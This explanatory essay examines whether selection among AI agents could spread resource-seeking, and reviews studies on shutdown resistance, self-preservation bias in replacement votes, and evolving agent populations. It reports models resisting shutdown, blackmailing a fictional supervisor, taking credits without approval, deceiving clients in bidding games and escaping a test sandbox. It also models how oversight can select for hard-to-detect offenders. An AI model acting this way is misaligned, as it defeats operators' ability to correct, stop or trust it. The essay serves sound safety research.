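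The comparison with cigarettes shows that human control over reproduction does not ensure a good result for everyone, since tobacco companies controlled every step of production and millions of people still became addicted. The comparison with dog breeds also has a limit. Dog owners wanted different things, such as herding, hunting or company. Businesses that deploy AI also want different services from it, but nearly all of them want those services to make money. Their choices can therefore produce many kinds of assistant and still push almost all of them towards higher earnings.

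### Systems without needs

Several critics argue that AI development gives systems no reason to be selfish. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the long-term prospects of AI, develops this argument in *The Resource Frame*, published in AI Prospects. Evolution acts on whole organisms, which must stay alive to leave descendants, so survival underlies everything else they do. AI developers select parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), designs and training methods by how well they perform tasks. An organism that dies early contributes nothing more, but a half-trained model can contribute a great deal, because training builds on each intermediate state. Nothing in this process rewards an individual system for continuing to exist.

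Drexler still sees dangers in AI. He accepts that systems can act on goals, partly because they learn from text written by people who want to live and gain power. He also expects selection to produce systems that are very good at giving people what they seem to want, as social media feeds already do. Such systems would cause harm by achieving a goal that people had chosen, and Drexler cites Christiano's essay on this danger.

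Francis Heylighen reaches a similar view from biology in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. A living thing must constantly rebuild itself from food and energy or it dies, and he traces all values to this need. An animal spits out a bitter berry, for example, because it evolved a distaste for bitterness that helps it avoid poison. Language models, by contrast, produce text for other people and take their goals from users' prompts, so he sees no motive in them to compete for resources. He also rejects instrumental convergence. He argues that the possible consequences of an action in the real world multiply too quickly for any computer to evaluate them all with a single utility function, so the ideal maximiser in instrumental convergence scenarios cannot exist.

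This objection applies to agents that calculate everything, such as those in the power-seeking theorems. A more limited agent can still work out, without calculating everything, that more computing time would help with its current task. Selection among systems also doesn't require any of them to have needs, as Spiegelman's experiment with RNA in a test tube showed.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry notes that a moth doesn't know the markings on its wings deceive birds, but the genes for those markings become more common when the deception works. He says a deployed language model has no such feedback, because its future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. This is an empirical claim, and it fails wherever deceiving customers raises revenue and the operator copies the systems with the highest revenue. According to Boudry, a Darwinian account of deception would require deceptive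 agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and their deceptiveness to be heritable and improve their fitness. Researchers could look for this in records of which systems an operator kept.

### Why Boudry ranks selection above instrumental convergence

Boudry nevertheless thinks evolution is a better-founded worry than instrumental convergence. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette, he calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and says it works in computers as well as in living cells. He thinks instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected, and he doesn't believe that intelligence automatically brings a wish to survive or dominate.

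His ranking is reasonable for AI systems that copy themselves without human control, because they closely resemble organisms in that respect. It is less useful for current systems, which he regards as domesticated. His proof comes from the evolution of living things over vast numbers of generations, and he denies that AI has gone through anything similar. Instrumental reasoning doesn't require generations, so a single agent could conclude on its first day of use that it should request more servers.

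Boudry also describes current systems as passive until someone gives them a task, with narrow goals tied to the context. Commenters on the essay objected that agents now pursue goals over increasingly long tasks. One cited the July 2026 incident in which an agent system running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is evidence about what agents do in pursuit of a task, so it bears on the mechanism he considers weaker. It does not show selection, because nobody had bred those agents from ancestors that carried out successful attacks.

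### The reply from Müller and colleagues

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding can go wrong even while people remain in charge. Testers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. If a system fails badly once in 10,000 tasks, a developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If customers then give it a million tasks, they can expect about 100 failures. Selecting among ten candidates doesn't solve this, because most or all of them will probably pass.

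Boudry accepts that testers will judge AI by its behaviour, but he points out that dog breeders did the same for millennia without understanding genetics. The two cases differ partly in scale, since a dangerous dog can bite a few people before its owner acts, while thousands of copies of a flawed AI model may be running when someone discovers the flaw.

Müller and colleagues also argue that the step from breeding to an ecosystem may be short. Deception gives a system leverage over people, which could help it gain other abilities, including the ability to copy itself with variations. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution. The experiments therefore support the claim that AI could enter an ecosystem, but they do not show that it already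 has.

They differ from Boudry on how to act under uncertainty. They invoke the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against grave harm, and want governments to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that delay does harm too. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although COVID itself caused more clots than the vaccine did. He grants that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment.

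All sides agree that nobody should release self-replicating AI agents, though Boudry thinks it plausible that someone eventually will. He accepts Müller and colleagues' warning that incomplete countermeasures would favour the systems best at evading them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a final victory for feral AI. He argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, naming as one exception the large animals that our ancestors hunted to extinction, and that feral AIs would face domesticated AIs on our side. His argument is against human extinction and leaves open how much computing power or money feral systems might hold during the contest.

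### Do people select for resource acquisition or against it?

Boudry is right that people reject systems that visibly disobey. Hendrycks is also right that people reward systems that help them compete, and he describes companies willingly handing over bank accounts. These claims are compatible because an assistant can be polite, obedient and very good at bringing in money.

Cattle show that selection by people can lead a species to gain a large share of resources without any drive for dominance. People bred cattle to be docile and productive, and gave them land, feed and protection from predators because they were useful. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals on Earth.

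Ramsey and Tao (2026) hold that selfishness is not the source of the danger. The livestock example is consistent with that view. If the harm comes from where resources end up, evidence that AI systems are not selfish addresses only part of the concern.

Much depends on whether a system has permission to use what it acquires. In the example of the operator with 1,000 assistants, suppose now that 900 stay within their computing budget and their number stays constant. The other 100 earn more by taking extra computing power, so the operator increases their number by 10% each month. If the operator willingly provides the extra power, they spread just as fast as the assistants that suggested further paid tasks.

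Now suppose the operator forbids the practice and deletes every assistant caught at it. Of the 100, 90 are easy to detect, and the operator catches 20% of them each month. The other 10 take the power in ways that the operator notices only 2% of the time. The numbers then develop as follows:

| | Start | After 20 months | After 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants within budget | 900 | 900 | 900 |
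| Easily detected offenders | 90 | 7 | 0 |
| Offenders that are hard to detect | 10 | 45 | 906 |
| Caught per month | 18 | 2 | 18 |

For the first 20 months the operator's policy appears to work, because the number of assistants caught each month falls from 18 to 2. After 60 months that number is back to 18, but about nine times as many assistants are taking extra power as at the start. The operator has selected against resource acquisition that is easy to see and for acquisition that is hard to see. To cancel the 10% monthly growth of the hard-to-see group, the operator would have to catch more than 9% of it each month.

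The example assumes that taking extra power increases revenue and that each copy is as hard to detect as its original. Assistants that take extra power would lose their advantage if customers left on discovering it, or if the operator stopped ranking assistants by revenue. In a breeder scenario, the operator can stop ranking them that way, but doing so costs money.

The comparison with cattle also fails because AI agents can control resources themselves. A farmer decides what a cow eats and can sell or slaughter it at any time, whereas an AI agent with a bank account and authority over other agents decides how to spend what it holds. Its owner can still close the account, but would lose the income and grow more slowly than a competitor who leaves a similar agent running.

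## Experiments on whether single AI models seek resources or resist shutdown

An AI agent with a bank account is harder to control if it reasons that money, or staying switched on, would help with its task. To look for such reasoning, researchers give a single model a task, put extra resources within reach or tell it to stop, and record what it does. A model may also take the resources or resist shutdown because it misreads conflicting instructions, or because it reproduces what people and fictional computers do under threat in its training texts.

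These causes should produce different results. If a model takes extra resources or avoids shutdown because it reasons that this will help it finish its task, it should do so more often when the task depends on it. If it is confused about its instructions, clearer ones should stop the behaviour. If it follows patterns in its training text, its behaviour should change with the wording and the role in the prompt, even when the behaviour serves no goal.

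### Taking more than a task needs

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to exceed its budget, and the agent can either request an extension or take credits from another team without the approval that finance requires. The researchers wrote eight versions of each task and ran each version three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software checked the final state of the computer, so the scores did not depend on the models' explanations.

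The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, taking it in 17% of their runs, while the other eight models took it in about 2%. These figures include two versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so the rate of rule-breaking may differ.

The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the researchers blocked the official procedure and left the shortcut as the only way to finish. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This pattern could come from reasoning about means, since the shortcut is most useful when nothing else works, or from simple persistence, where a model tries one thing after another until the task is done.

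*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) looked for resource-gathering that the task did not require. Seven models administered a Linux computer through 2,800 tasks, and in some conditions the prompt threatened to terminate a model that passed too few tests. Language models acting as judges flagged hoarded resources, unnecessary data collection and similar behaviour. The judges flagged too much, so the researchers corrected the counts against human annotations, which gave rates from 0 to about 5% per model. When the researchers prompted models to seek power, the judges detected it every time, though prompted power-seeking is probably easier to spot than the spontaneous kind. Gaming the tests and resisting changes to a goal were more pronounced problems.

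Excess access seems far more common when experiments measure which tools agents choose. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with more access than they needed in over 30% of cases. This does not show that the agents were seeking access, since they may have picked the more powerful tool because it looked more likely to work.

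### Stopping when told to

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) tested how seven models responded when a request to stop was inserted into recordings of AI agents working on software. It used 50 recordings from each of three sources, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording, for 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator.

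Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on those in Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% of tests built from real developers' conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of tests in each of the three settings. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model whose files are public, failed in 11.7% of tests on Terminal-Bench 2.

Some of the models' stated reasons concern the task. Kimi K3 confirmed the signature on one request and still postponed shutdown, because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. It also treated a warning about its token budget (its allowance of text to process) as a reason to hurry. The wording that announced the task's cancellation produced the lowest rate in all three settings. This fits the idea that models carry on for the sake of the task, since continuing a cancelled task achieves nothing.

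Other refusals reflect doubt about who sent the request. On Terminal-Bench 2, 39% of the non-compliant responses called the request suspicious. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, the refusal rate on that benchmark rose from 0% to 23% for Fable 5, and to 47.5% for Qwen. They also hid stop requests in files that agents read while working. Agents should ignore these requests, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, and Fable 5 for one. If a model always obeys stop requests and can't check who sent them, an outsider can easily switch it off.

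The best-known earlier test came from Palisade Research in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

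Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* rebuilt Palisade's shutdown test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes of each version. It counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, a stricter standard than Palisade used.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Partway through the task, the next request will cause shutdown | 7% |
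| The same, with an earlier instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The same, and shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shut down, but only after finishing the task | 100% |

If the model had a survival drive, the fourth version should have triggered it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 episodes each. DeepMind's team concluded that the resistance occurred because it was unclear which of two instructions took priority. In a third of the non-compliant episodes of the first version, the model's written reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

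Palisade's researchers largely accept this explanation. They attribute the resistance to something like a drive to complete the task, and say they never claimed that the models have a general wish to survive. But they dispute that clear instructions are enough to stop the resistance, because the same kind of instruction did not eliminate it in every model they tested. DeepMind's team found that Palisade's clarified wording was less effective than its own, even in DeepMind's version of the test, so small changes in wording matter a great deal.

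Commenters on DeepMind's post disagreed about whether avoiding shutdown to finish a task counts as instrumental convergence. One distinguished a narrow form, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, from a general form, in which training has made the model preserve itself whatever it is doing, and argued that the experiments show only the narrow form. Another replied that the narrow form is the whole theory, since shutdown would interrupt nearly any task. This reply is consistent with Omohundro and Bostrom, whose arguments never required a separate survival drive. But the experiments also show that an explicit instruction can outweigh a model's reason to avoid shutdown, at least when only a few maths problems are at stake. Thorstad notes that nothing in Palisade's test involved serious harm.

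Biyani and colleagues point out two further gaps in their test. The test covers only goals that appear in the prompt, so it can't show how a model would act on a goal it had acquired in training. It also starts when the request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

### Facing replacement

Models often argue against their own replacement, but it is doubtful that they reach this position by reasoning. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, put the same upgrade decision to each of 23 models twice, once with the model as the system in use and once with it as the proposed successor. Both systems had the same test scores. The researchers counted how often a model voted to keep the old system when it was that system and to replace it when it was the successor. Thirteen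 of the 23 did this in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it in 3.5%.

More reasoning made the inconsistency rarer. The rate for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 70% on its lowest reasoning setting to 38% on its highest. If the model had been working out why survival was useful, more reasoning should, if anything, have raised the rate. The prompts also gave the models no unfinished task that replacement would interrupt. More likely, a model told which side it is on argues for that side, as people do in much of the text it learned from. Reasoning may also help a model notice that it is being tested. Telling one reasoning model that it was being evaluated cut its rate from 33% to 20%.

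A low rate of resisting replacement doesn't prove good judgement either. When Migliarini and colleagues used real models' names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any competitor, including some with lower scores.

The most widely reported result on replacement comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), which placed 16 models from several developers in simulated scenarios. In one, a model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation.

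The 2025 models acknowledged the ethical objections in their reasoning and went ahead, which looks like they chose their means deliberately. But the scenario paired a threat with a compromising secret, as a thriller would. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that such tests can't easily distinguish a model's own tendency from its compliance with a fictional role.

The more recent result of zero blackmail is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to the test reduced blackmail significantly without improving results on a separate alignment assessment. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while acting as agents, so the end of blackmail in one scenario did not end misbehaviour in others.

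Other tests score only what a model writes. InstrumentalEval, from the 2025 paper *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, was built to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) examines saved stages of the open model OLMo-3 for the same kind of behaviour. A judge model reads answers to prompts, such as one about organising a climate conference, and scores each from 0 to 1 for unrequested goals like acquiring resources. An answer that repeats a familiar story about a scheming computer could therefore get the same score as one containing a plan the model had worked out.

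### Survival without a task

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave models no goal. Their agents moved around a grid, collecting energy and dying when it ran out. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that they could share energy, or kill another agent and take its energy. In the harshest trials, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and none to collect on the grid.

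GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of these trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash in 50%. The two Claude models and the two GPT-4.1 models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy. In one explanation, GPT-4o said that taking the other's energy "may be the only way to survive". It treated the attack as a means to survival, which was its goal because the prompt gave it no other. Masumori and Ikegami attribute this to human-written text, which contains a lot of reasoning about how to survive.

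Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%. The researchers suggest that the original aggression may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct. The drop is equally consistent with GPT-4o continuing a survival story when the prompt reads like one. Chance may also explain part of it. Every rate reported for these trials is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the sentence and in one with it, and a gap at least that large would arise about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect.

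In another experiment, the agents had to fetch treasure. When the only route crossed poison that the prompt called deadly, GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100% to 33%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still crossed it every time. An agent that dies on the way can't deliver the treasure, so turning back does not show that it valued survival above the task.

Fortune (2026) reported on University of California experiments in which models acted to keep other models running. The researchers suggested a similar explanation, that human data may have given the models the impulse to protect others.

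### From one model to a population

In all these experiments the researchers choose the models, and nobody copies the ones that gained most. A positive result therefore shows that a model has a trait, but not whether the trait would help it spread. Suppose every copy of a model ignores 2% of stop requests at random. An operator who copies the instances that kept running gets new instances that also ignore 2%, because the original instances differed only by chance, and copying does not pass that difference on.

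Differences between models, such as Qwen's 11.7% and Fable 5's 0% on the same benchmark, are heritable, but which model spreads depends on what people reward. An operator who needs agents to stop reliably would drop Qwen. Another might choose it for its price and get its resistance to shutdown as a correlated trait. Anthropic's retraining reduced blackmail, so a 96% rate in one generation of Claude was a poor predictor of the rate in the next.

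A negative result on these tests does not rule out resource acquisition through competition. The 100 assistants that end their answers by suggesting a paid task would pass all of these tests, and their share of computing power would still grow. *SysAdmin* would not flag that growth because it counts only what an agent takes beyond its task, and here the operator gives the assistants the computing power.

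Selection could also spread a habit that looks harmless in a single test. If agents with broad access finish more tasks, an operator who keeps the agents with the best completion rates will keep the ones that choose tools with more access than they need, whatever their reason.

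## Experiments with evolving populations of language-model agents

Researchers can test whether a behavior spreads only in a population where some agents do better than others and the successful ones shape the next round. Since 2024, several teams have built such populations from language models.

Experiments differ in what passes from one round to the next, which may be the text of an agent's instructions, the model's weights, or only a record of earlier results. They also differ in how much agents know about the contest. An agent that can see what wins may work out a better strategy by itself, in which case its success is poor evidence of selection.

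### An arithmetic market

The 20 agents in the arithmetic experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues differed only in their system prompts. They never learned the payment rule, so they could not strategise. In each round, all 20 received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning switched off, though they could still write out their working before answering.

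Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token (a word or part of a word) the agent wrote cost 1 unit. The researchers removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, they picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had a language model rewrite that agent's system prompt "with variation". They gave that model no information about the market either. They ran each condition ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

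In the market with fines, average accuracy rose from 37% in the first round to 94% in the last. In the market that charged for tokens, it fell from 37% to 10%. Every run of the first market ended with higher accuracy than any run of the second.

The payment rules explain both directions of change. With fines, an agent that gets 37% of its answers right loses 215 units a round on average. It breaks even at 80% and gains 70 a round at 94%. With a charge for tokens, the average agent at the start wrote 309 tokens and lost 209 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in its fifth round. An agent that writes fewer than 100 tokens never goes bankrupt, however bad its arithmetic. By the last round, average token use had fallen to 160, which still meant a loss of 60 a round, so there was still pressure towards shorter answers.

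The agents inherited text, so the researchers could read what had evolved. Late prompts in the market with fines contained instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations, while those in the other market contained instructions to show no reasoning. One prompt from that second market included the words "Silence is mandatory".

Accuracy fell in the second market, which did not reward it, because it was correlated with token use. The correlation was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents in the experiment. It was 0.78 among agents in the neutral condition, where profit played no part, so selection did not create the link. The model multiplies large numbers better when it writes out the steps. An operator who kept the cheapest agents would therefore also keep the less accurate ones. Customers who checked the answers would presumably stop paying, but Pilgrim and colleagues point out that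 in some fields customers can't or don't check.

### Separating selection from rewriting

In the neutral condition, which removed two agents a round and chose parents at random, accuracy ended at 67% and token use at 383. Pilgrim and colleagues compared each of the ten final values from each market with each of the ten from the neutral runs. The market with fines had higher final accuracy in 84 of the 100 pairings. The market that charged for tokens had lower final accuracy in 96 and used fewer tokens in all 100. These three differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

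The fourth did not. Token use in the market with fines rose from 312 to 443, but it was higher than in the neutral runs in only 67 of the 100 pairings, which chance could easily produce. Rewriting alone lengthened the answers by more than half as much as the market did. This result comes closest to growth in resource use, because tokens take computing power. If selection for accuracy had clearly raised token use, it would have reproduced the earlier example in which assistants that earn more also happen to write longer answers. The other market halved token use, so competition can also reduce a population's consumption when agents have to pay for what they use.

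Comparison with the neutral runs may understate selection in the market with fines. That market replaced an average of 0.74 agents a round, while the neutral runs replaced two, so the market's prompts were rewritten far less often. If rewriting tends to lengthen prompts and answers, the neutral runs had more opportunity to drift that way. Pilgrim and colleagues chose two removals a round to match or exceed turnover in both markets, and turnover in the token market was 1.99.

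In 8 of the 10 runs of the token market, the entire final population descended from just one of the 20 founding agents. This never happened in the neutral runs. On average, descendants of 1.3 founders survived in the token market, 5.1 in the market with fines and 6.7 in the neutral runs. These counts alone don't prove that the winning founders had better prompts. The researchers drew every parent in the markets from the five most profitable agents, which would narrow the ancestry quickly even if profits were pure luck. The difference in behaviour between the markets and the neutral runs does show that the prompts mattered.

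Pilgrim and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration of one set of sufficient conditions and list its limits. They used one model and one kind of task, and they ran a pilot to choose the rewriting instruction, population size and number of rounds. They chose five-digit numbers because agents in the pilot got about half the problems right, which left room for accuracy to rise or fall. The two markets differ in both fines and token charges, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either price, and no market charged for both at once. To exclude strategy and collusion, the researchers didn't let agents communicate, trade or set prices, but real markets have these features.

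### Agents that know what wins

An earlier experiment selected agents directly by the resources they held. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units of a resource. In every round, half of them could give some of their units to a partner, who received double the amount. Donors could see how their partner had recently treated others. After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most resources survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. The experiment ran for ten generations.

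Everyone ends up richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping what it has. Even under selection for wealth, average resources rose in three of five runs with agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the agents gave more. Those three runs began with average donations of 50%, 53% and 54%, and the other two began with 44% and 47%, so small differences at the start may have decided the outcome. With GPT-4o, average resources fell in all five runs.

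Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to maximise their units and said that the best-performing half would survive. The agents could therefore reason about the contest, and their strategies grew more elaborate over the generations. The experiment also had no neutral condition, in which survival would not depend on performance. In the best Claude run, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that some of the change may have come from the way each model rewrites a strategy.

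Other work described as evolution changes agents without copying or removing any. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents bid against each other for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and limits. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the bidders' claims, and the auditor, who compared those claims with the profiles. After a session, the agent reviewed what it and its opponent had done and rewrote its own instructions.

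When the instructions said nothing about deception, GPT-5 won 6% of contracts before the rewrite and 48% after it. The share of its conversational turns that contained a false claim rose from 64% to 78%. Both measures rose for all six models. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in biology means one that rarer alternatives can't displace once it is common. Their experiment doesn't test that, because each agent rewrote its instructions only once and no strategy had to persist in a population.

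It is also unclear how much the extra deception contributed to the wins. DeepSeek's model increased its share of deceptive turns the most, by 20 points, but its win rate rose the least, by 16 points. All the models already deceived in at least 84% of sessions before they rewrote anything, so the experiment shows deception increasing, not emerging. Ying and colleagues also had some agents reflect with honesty as a guide. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract. It made false claims in about 40% of its turns, and made more of them per session than agents that had reflected without guidance.

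Agents can change their behaviour without any change to their instructions if they can see a record of which past choices were rewarded. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained a small Qwen model to use a coding tool on maths problems. They then gave it easy problems, which it could solve more efficiently without the tool, and let it see the record of those rounds. Without any easy rounds, the model used the tool on 57.3% of hard problems. After five, it used the tool on 17.2%, and its accuracy on hard problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

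Han and colleagues describe this as a drift towards self-interested behaviour, but it lowered the agent's average return on a hard problem from about 2.47 units to 1.97. Under their scoring, a correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 units, with 0.7 deducted for using the tool and 0.2 for answering directly. The model had carried over a habit that suited easy problems, which looks more like a mistaken generalisation than calculated self-interest.

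In a second experiment, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. Colluders gained if enough others joined them and lost if too few did. When collusion required four agents to succeed, training against it cut the initial rate from 76.8% to as little as 35.7%, but the rate then climbed as agents saw collusion succeed. When it required six or eight, collusion mostly died out within three rounds. Imitation strengthened whichever choice had worked first. In a third setting, where agents had to push a number up or down in a negotiation, the effect of training lasted. The trained model rarely broke its assigned role throughout the six rounds, while the untrained model did so increasingly often. This result is more encouraging than the paper's general conclusion that alignment training offers only limited protection.

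Copying strategies also changes a population differently from learning in context. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compares simple rule-based agents with language-model agents that share a stock of resources. Among the rule-based agents, a mixture of altruists and selfish agents typically did best when resources were plentiful, because selection had a wider variety of strategies to act on. The language-model agents adjusted only to what was in their context and did not copy one another's strategies outright. They stayed closer to the norm they started with, and the mixture was not consistently best.

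### Food, attacks and offspring

Other researchers let agents die and reproduce inside a simulated world. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a grid where they could gather food, trade, attack or move. Each agent used up a fixed amount of food every turn and died when it had none left. Agents traded most at a medium rate, completing 29 trades when they used 5 units a turn, compared with 11 or 12 at 2 units and 8 at 7 units, where most of them died quickly.

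In a variant with a low food requirement, eight agents could propose to reproduce and eight others could accept or refuse. Pasichnyk recorded no attacks in this game and 76 in a comparable game without mating. But the two games differed in grid size, length and available actions, and he ran the mating version only once. He describes mating as a gentler pressure that everyone survives, yet 7 of the game's 19 agents died.

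Very little could evolve in this experiment. Offspring inherited a blend of their parents' numerical abilities, such as strength and speed, with some mutation, but only three were born. Every agent used the same model and made decisions in the same way, and no strategy passed from one game to the next. The peak of 29 trades also comes from a single run.

In the grid world where Masumori and Ikegami tested attacks, agents with plenty of energy reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially for 200 steps. Such growth involves selection only if a heritable difference makes some agents reproduce faster than others.

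### Training on the winning message

Selection can also act on a model's weights. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model only on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

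The trained models usually won more often and usually misbehaved more often, but from a low base. Llama, trained with the second method, beat its original self in 55.9% of sales contests, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 to about 27 pitches in 1,024. Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of contests, and the share that contained invented figures rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's posts also won more often, but their share of invented figures fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The paper's best-known figures, a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, combine results from two training methods.

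With a second simulated audience, described by age, income and education instead of short biographies, win rates still rose but harm increased less consistently. Misrepresentation and populist language increased on average. Invented figures in campaign speeches did not increase, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou also showed sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices. Those choices came from only 38 participants, and the significance test treats each choice as independent, so the result is less certain than the reported probability suggests. A larger problem is that the researchers did not train a control model on pitches picked at random from its own output, so some of the change may come from further training itself.

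The models had instructions to win over customers or voters while staying true to the facts. They could therefore think about how to persuade, and they wrote out their thoughts before each message. But the instructions left out that the winning messages would shape the next version. As in the arithmetic market, the models could not plan for the selection itself.

### Whether resource acquisition has evolved

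An experiment would show resource acquisition evolving without reasoning if agents came to take more of something useful for many purposes, if this happened because people or automatic rules copied the agents that took more, and if no agent had worked out that taking more would benefit it. None of these experiments meets all three conditions, and Pilgrim and colleagues mention none that does in their review of related work.

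| Experiment | What changes between rounds | Are agents copied or removed? | Could agents reason about the contest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompts | Yes | No |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Written strategies | Yes | Yes, they knew the goal and who would survive |
| Ying and colleagues | An agent's own instructions | No | Yes, they saw the results |
| Han and colleagues | The record of past rewards | No | Yes, they saw the rewards |
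| Pasichnyk | Numerical abilities of offspring | Yes, but only three births | Yes, they saw their own food and health |
| El and Zou | Model weights | Only the winning messages carry over | Partly, they knew whom to persuade |

The arithmetic market comes closest to meeting the second and third conditions. Its agents became better at earning currency, and in the market with fines the average result went from a loss of 215 units a round to a gain of 70. But agents could earn currency only by answering and could not spend it on anything, so they evolved better arithmetic. The donor game comes closest to meeting the first two conditions, since it selected agents for the units they held and its agents knew this. The trading agents in *Economy of Minds* also spread by gaining wealth, but their rising wealth might reflect only greater usefulness.

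The experiments support two of the steps in the selection argument. Copying profitable agents can change a population's behaviour a great deal within 25 rounds, even though no agent has information about the cause, and it can change traits that nobody explicitly rewarded. The argument also requires a tendency to take resources that varies between agents, passes to their copies and leads to more copying, and the experiments have not shown this.

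### An experiment that would test it

Pilgrim and colleagues' market could be adapted to test this. Each agent would get a small allowance of computing time for its problems and a tool for reserving more, which it could keep for later tasks of any kind. A scheduler would send more paid problems to agents with more reserved time. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrites their prompts would be told about this rule, and each agent would see only one problem at a time. Some prompts would probably lead agents to reserve more, perhaps by urging them to be well prepared. Those agents would earn more, so the researchers would copy them more often.

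Two comparisons would show whether selection had caused any rise in reserving. The first would pair each market run with a neutral run that had the same number of removals in the same rounds, which would avoid the mismatch in turnover. The second would use a market in which the scheduler ignores reserved time. If reserving rose there as well, it would be because the agents that tended to reserve also had another trait that earned money, such as working carefully.

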